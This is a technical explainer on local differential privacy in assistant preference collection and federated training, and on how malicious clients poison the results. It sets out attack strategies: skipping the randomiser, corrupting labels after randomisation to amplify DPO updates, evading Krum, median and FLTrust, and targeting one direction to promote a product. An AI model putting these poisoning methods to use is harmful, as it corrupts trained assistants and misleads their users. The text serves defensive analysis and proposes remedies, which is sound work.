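The secure hardware in Google's new system adds the privacy noise on the server, so users have to trust the processor. A phone can instead randomise its user's choice before sending it, which gives local differential privacy without requiring trust in the server. Google and Apple have both collected statistics from users' devices this way. But the server can't tell whether a phone ran the randomiser, and a client that skips it gains much more influence than one that lies about the choice but still runs it.

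### Randomised response

The usual method for a single label is randomised response, which dates from 1965 and was first a way to get honest answers in surveys. If the user chose draft A, the phone reports A with probability

$$k = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1}$$

and B otherwise. With $\varepsilon=1$, the phone reports the true choice 73.1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it does so 52.5% of the time, so a single report is little better than a coin toss.

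The server can't recover anyone's choice, but it can estimate how many users prefer A. If a share $r$ of the reports are A, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac12 + c(\varepsilon)\Big(r-\frac12\Big), \qquad c(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2k-1} = \frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1}.$$

The randomiser pulls the reports towards an even split, and the server corrects for this by multiplying by $c(\varepsilon)$, which is about 2.16 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 20 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The correction also multiplies the effect of false reports by the same factor.

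### What one per cent of clients can do

Suppose 60% of users prefer A and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Honest clients then report A 50.5% of the time. If 1% of clients skip the randomiser and always report A, the share of A reports rises to 51.0%, and the server's estimate rises from 60% to 69.9%. If the same clients instead run the randomiser on a false preference for A, the estimate is only 60.4%.

The last column of the table shows how many clients would have to skip the randomiser and always report B to lower the estimate to 50%.

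| Privacy | Estimate if 1% lie | Estimate if 1% skip the randomiser | Clients needed to erase A's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 60.4% | 16.7% |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 60.4% | 61.0% | 8.5% |
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 60.4% | 69.9% | 1.0% |

The server has no outliers to remove, because there are only two possible reports and honest phones often send each one. It might notice a phone that reported A on the same question 30 times in a row. An attacker can avoid being noticed by running the randomiser normally on every subject except painkillers.

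Adding more users doesn't solve the problem either. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the estimate from 10,000 honest users has a random error of about 10 percentage points, so the attack would look like random error. With a million users, the random error falls to 1 point, but 1% of clients can still shift the estimate by 10 points.

The factor is larger if the guarantee has to cover everything a user reports. The privacy losses from separate labels add up, so a total of $\varepsilon=1$ over 30 labels allows only $\varepsilon=1/30$ for each. The server must then multiply by a factor of about 60.

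### Why other private protocols have the same weakness

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that randomised response shares this weakness with every protocol in which each of $n$ users sends one message with local privacy $\varepsilon$. Attackers who control $m$ of the users can shift the estimate for a yes-or-no question by an amount of order $m/(\varepsilon n)$. If they lied about their preferences but followed the protocol, they could shift it by only about $m/n$.

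The proof has two steps. First, any private method of reporting a binary answer is equivalent to running randomised response and then processing its output, so an attack on randomised response works against every such method. Second, the attackers pick $m$ users at random and have them all report A. The resulting messages look much like those of an honest population in which A is more popular.

For example, suppose a million users are evenly split, attackers control 10,000 of them, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. By the formula in the proof, the server can't reliably distinguish these users' messages from those of an honest population in which 62% prefer A. A better statistical method on the server can't help, because the messages themselves are so similar.

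The attack gets stronger when users choose among more than two answers. With $d$ possible answers, attackers can distort the estimated distribution by about $\sqrt d\, m/(\varepsilon n)$, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. They pick a random half of the answers and make that half look more popular. A private message reveals little about which answer a user gave, and even less about which half contains it. For identifying the half, the effective $\varepsilon$ is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so the server's correction is larger by the same factor.

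Cheu and colleagues put the share of attackers that makes the estimate worthless at roughly $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of possible answers. If an assistant asks users to rank five drafts, $d$ is 120, and the share is about 9% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.9% at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The table gives the errors for the best protocols they found, again without constants and most logarithmic factors.

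| What the server estimates | Error from privacy alone | Extra error from $m$ attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who prefer A | $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ | $m/(\varepsilon n)$ |
| Shares of $d$ answers, errors added up | $d/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ | $\sqrt d\,m/(\varepsilon n)$ |
| Shares of $d$ answers, largest single error | $\sqrt{\log d}/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ | $m/(\varepsilon n)$ |
| Average of updates with $d$ parameters | $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ | $m/(\varepsilon n)$ |

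### Leaving the attacker only one bit

Protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly in how well they resist attackers. In the most resistant protocols, the server makes most of the random choices and each phone sends a single bit.

For the ranking question, the server publishes a random list of 120 plus and minus signs for each phone, one per possible ranking. The phone looks up the sign for its user's ranking, runs randomised response on it and sends the result. The server multiplies each phone's list by its reply and averages the results across phones. The sign listed for the user's ranking always matches the one the phone looked up, while the other signs cancel on average.

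If each phone drew its own list of signs and sent the whole list, honest users would produce exactly the same statistics. But attackers could then all send the same chosen list, and their distortion would grow with $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. For $d = 120$ rankings, the distortion would be about 11 times as large.

The better protocol limits attackers who want to distort the whole distribution. It does little against an attacker who wants to promote one ranking, because each malicious phone can still send whichever bit raises that ranking's count. Each malicious phone contributes $c(\varepsilon)/n$ in both designs.

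A more complete remedy is to ensure that clients run the randomiser. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, and they mention cryptographic versions of randomised response from 2004 and 2006 that force clients to sample from the correct distribution. With either method, attackers could only lie about the label they feed into the randomiser, which would shift the estimate in the example by 0.4 points instead of 10.

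Another remedy is to have a trusted program, or cryptography that imitates one, count the true labels and then add noise to the total. With 10,000 labels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 votes, or 0.14 percentage points, compared with 10 points for randomised response. The attackers can't skip this noise because their phones don't produce it.

### Lying before or after the randomiser

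Training an assistant on randomised labels raises the same problem. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, compared an attacker who corrupts some labels before randomisation with one who changes the randomiser's output.

A user who deliberately taps the wrong draft falsifies the label before the randomiser runs. Malware that alters the outgoing message, or software that impersonates the app, acts after it. An attacker who compromises a phone therefore also acts after the randomiser, unless they can change only what the user appears to tap.

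To train on randomised labels, the server corrects each label in the loss. Let $\ell$ be 1 if the phone reports A and 0 if it reports B. The server replaces $\ell$ with

$$\tilde\ell = c(\varepsilon)\,\big(\ell-(1-k)\big),$$

which equals the true label on average. At $\varepsilon=1$, a report of A counts as 1.58 and a report of B as −0.58. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, they count as 10.5 and −9.5.

In DPO, the pair then pushes the model by $\beta(\tilde\ell-\sigma(z))\,v$, where $z$ is A's reward minus B's and $v$ is the direction that favours A. Swapping a label after the randomiser changes this push by $c(\varepsilon)\beta v$, compared with $\beta v$ when there is no randomiser, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ one swapped report has the same effect as 20 ordinary label swaps. rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy preferences, uses the same correction and gave little protection in Fu and colleagues' poisoning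 tests.

Zhou and colleagues proved limits on how much worse the trained assistant can be than a good one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labels that the attacker changes, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of pairs. Leaving out common factors and minor terms, the limits for both DPO and training through a reward model are

$$\text{before: } \sqrt\alpha + c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{d/n}, \qquad \text{after: } c(\varepsilon)\sqrt\alpha + c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{d/n}.$$

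The second term shrinks as the dataset grows. The first doesn't, and tampering after the randomiser multiplies it by $c(\varepsilon)$.

If the pairs cover every direction in which the model could change, the limit for training through a reward model improves from $\sqrt\alpha$ to $\alpha$ when users lie, and from $c(\varepsilon)\sqrt\alpha$ to $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$ when phones are tampered with. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, tampering on 0.5% of phones then adds as much to the limit as lies from 10% of users.

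The common factors differ between the two training methods. A reward model can be combined with a cautious rule that discounts replies unlike those in the data, so the data only need to cover the behaviour of a good assistant. DPO has no such rule, so its limit depends on how well the data cover every assistant it might produce, and that coverage is usually much worse.

For reward models, these results assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and for DPO, they assume that the assistant is log-linear. The attacker may inspect all the data before choosing which labels to change, but can't alter the requests or replies. The privacy guarantee covers only the label, though a user who asks the assistant to draft a message to an oncologist may care more about hiding the request than which draft they picked.

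Zhou and colleagues proved only upper bounds. They conjecture that the factor $c(\varepsilon)$ is unavoidable when the data cover every direction, but suspect it could be reduced to $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)}$ in the general case.

### The GPT-2 test

Zhou and colleagues also tried both orders on a neural network, GPT2-large. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 pairs of answers to financial questions, in which the low-risk answer was always preferred. They trained the model with rDPO, then had another language model compare the trained model's answers with those from before preference training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over five runs.

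| Privacy | No attack | 10% corrupted before randomising | 10% corrupted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=1$ | not reported | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 65.8% | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The order mattered in the direction the theory predicts, and the effect was larger with stronger privacy. The gap at $\varepsilon=1$ could be chance, because the results varied by about 5 points between runs. Chance is a less likely explanation at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where they varied by less than 3 points.

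The attack in this test was weak, though. It picked labels at random and made them false, and an attacker who chose the most damaging pairs could probably do more damage. The number of false labels also depended on whether corruption came before or after the randomiser. Under the test's procedure at $\varepsilon=0.5$, corruption before the randomiser leaves about 40.2% of labels false, compared with 44.0% for corruption afterwards, because the randomiser flips some of the corrupted labels back by chance.

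### Sharper bounds, and a wider gap

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory beyond linear models. It replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which limits how much a single false label can add to the loss. It again found that corruption after the randomiser is worse than corruption before it. But when a trusted party adds the noise centrally, the errors due to privacy and corruption add together.

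*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) gives a better analysis of the same algorithm. The table compares the corruption terms when attackers control 1% of labels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, leaving out a factor common to all the terms.

| Analysis | Before the randomiser | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Wu and colleagues | $\sqrt\alpha=0.10$ | $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\alpha}=0.45$ | 4.5 |
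| Weng and colleagues | $\alpha=0.01$ | $c(\varepsilon)\alpha=0.20$ | 20 |

Both guarantees improved, but the one for honest randomisers improved more, so the gap between them grew. Weng and colleagues also argue, from known lower bounds for simpler problems, that their bounds can't be improved apart from the common factor. The penalty of $c(\varepsilon)$ for tampering after the randomiser is therefore not a weakness of the proof. The common factor is large, however, because it grows as $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For $R=2$ it is at least about 55 before the other terms, so the bounds are more useful for comparing the two orders than for predicting an assistant's quality.

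They also cover an assistant that keeps learning from its users. In each round, a user compares a reply from the current model with one from a fixed reference model, and the assistant trains on all the randomised labels so far. The same two corruption terms appear even if attackers adapt their false labels to earlier rounds.

The attacker in both papers is weaker than the one in the linear theory. Each label has an independent chance $\alpha$ of coming from a bad source, so the attacker can't pick the most damaging pairs, as it can when it flips selected labels in pooled data. Weng and colleagues leave an attacker who can pick pairs as an open problem for general models.

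Their experiments also had no attackers. They compared three losses on a public safety dataset at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and with each loss the trained models won between 61.5% and 62.0% of comparisons. A different loss is unlikely to remove the attackers' advantage, because on a single question with many answers, all three losses give the same estimate as the formula for $\hat p$, including the 69.9% in the example.

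### Noise on a whole update

In ordinary federated learning, the phone sends an update instead of a label, and it can hide the update by adding random noise to every parameter. Suppose each phone clips its update to a length of 1, and the whole update must satisfy $\varepsilon=1$ with a one-in-a-million allowance for the guarantee to fail. The standard formula for Gaussian noise then gives a standard deviation of about 10.6 per parameter. For a LoRA adapter with 12,288 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1,175, over a thousand times that of the update.

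This noise defeats the robust rules one after another:

- **Norm clipping.** A limit that accepts honest noisy updates must be about 1,175. One attacker among 1,000 clients can then move the average by 1.2, more than all the honest updates could move it together.
- **Krum.** Two honest noisy updates are about 1,660 apart. A harmful update of length 1,000 is only about 1,540 from each of them, so it looks more typical than they do and Krum tends to pick it.
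- **The median.** Ten attackers among 1,000 clients can shift each parameter's median by only about 0.13. Over 12,288 parameters, these shifts add up to a length of about 15, while the honest signal is at most 1.
- **FLTrust.** The noise makes honest updates point in almost random directions, so their average trust score is about 0.004. An attacker who guesses the server's reference update and sends one at 45 degrees to it scores 0.71, about 200 times as much.

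A server using FLTrust could reject scores that are too high to come from an honest client, but the attacker could respond by adding its own noise.

The proof behind Krum also fails. For 100 clients and 10 attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' condition requires the total noise to be less than a twenty-first of the gradient's length. If the privacy guarantee covered only one preference pair instead of the whole update, each phone could reduce the noise by averaging over more pairs, but it would need about 25,000 to meet the condition.

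### The three-way trade-off

*Fixing by Mixing* and the other analyses of robust rules measured robustness without formal privacy. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) analyses both together, for clients that protect their data from the server and from one another. The training error has one part from privacy, one from robustness, and a third that arises only because the system needs both. Any algorithm that offers strong privacy and robustness therefore loses more accuracy than the first two parts account for.

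The same analysis finds that when a model has more parameters than there are attackers, privacy alone causes more error than the extra part does. Language models nearly always meet this condition, even if only an adapter is trained. The comparison mostly reflects how much accuracy has already been lost to privacy. In the adapter example, averaging 1,000 honest updates still leaves noise with a length of about 37, while the signal's length is at most 1. Reducing the noise to the length of the signal would take about 1.4 million clients in a single round.

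Total error is also the wrong measure for a targeted attack. The noise of length 37 is spread over 12,288 directions, so it is only about 0.34 in any one of them. An attacker who wants to promote one brand of painkiller needs to succeed in only one direction.

The server can use this difference too. If ten attackers send harmful updates of length 1,175 in the same direction, the updates the server receives vary more than a hundred times as much in that direction as in the others. Spectral rules, which detect high-variance directions, could catch these updates. The server would need a table of about 151 million numbers for one adapter, which it could handle, but 1.5 trillion for a hundred adapters.

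Privacy noise might also have a benefit. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) studies how well a model performs on new data rather than its training data. Noise raises the training error because it makes it harder for the server to separate honest updates from Byzantine ones, but it could also partly offset the harm that Byzantine clients do to performance on new data. As the title indicates, that performance does not always get steadily worse as privacy increases.

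The one-bit approach of Cheu and colleagues also limits attackers. The server assigns each phone a random direction, and the phone reports, after randomised response, whether its update points along that direction or against it. For updates of length 1 and $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker can move the average by only about $2.16/n$ in a direction of its choice, compared with $1{,}175/n$ when it can send a whole noisy update. Averaging out the noise still takes many clients, as the error in the average is about 9.5 with 1,000 clients and about 0.3 with a million.

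### Noise that cancels between clients

Phones can reduce the loss of accuracy by adding noise that cancels in pairs, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each pair of phones generates its shared noise from a secret random seed. Every phone also adds a little independent noise, which is the only noise left in the sum.

In the adapter example with 1,000 clients, this design can reduce the length of the noise in the average from 37 to about 1.7 with the same privacy guarantee. Unlike the masks in secure aggregation, the shared noise has a limited size, so the server can still make rough comparisons between updates. But each update is at least as noisy as before, so the design doesn't help Krum or the median. Krum outputs one client's update with all its noise, and the median doesn't sum the updates, so the shared noise doesn't cancel.

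The design works better with rules that remove a few suspicious clients and average the rest. Each removal leaves behind the noise that the removed client shared with the others. If the server drops 10 of the 1,000 clients, the noise in the average rises from 1.7 to about 5.5, still far below 37. Removing an honest user by mistake therefore makes the average less accurate and also loses that user's preferences.

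Attackers can also give their seeds to a dishonest server, which can then subtract the noise those attackers share with a victim. The victim loses only about 1% of the variance of its protective noise if 1% of clients do this, but loses most of it if fake accounts make up most of a round.
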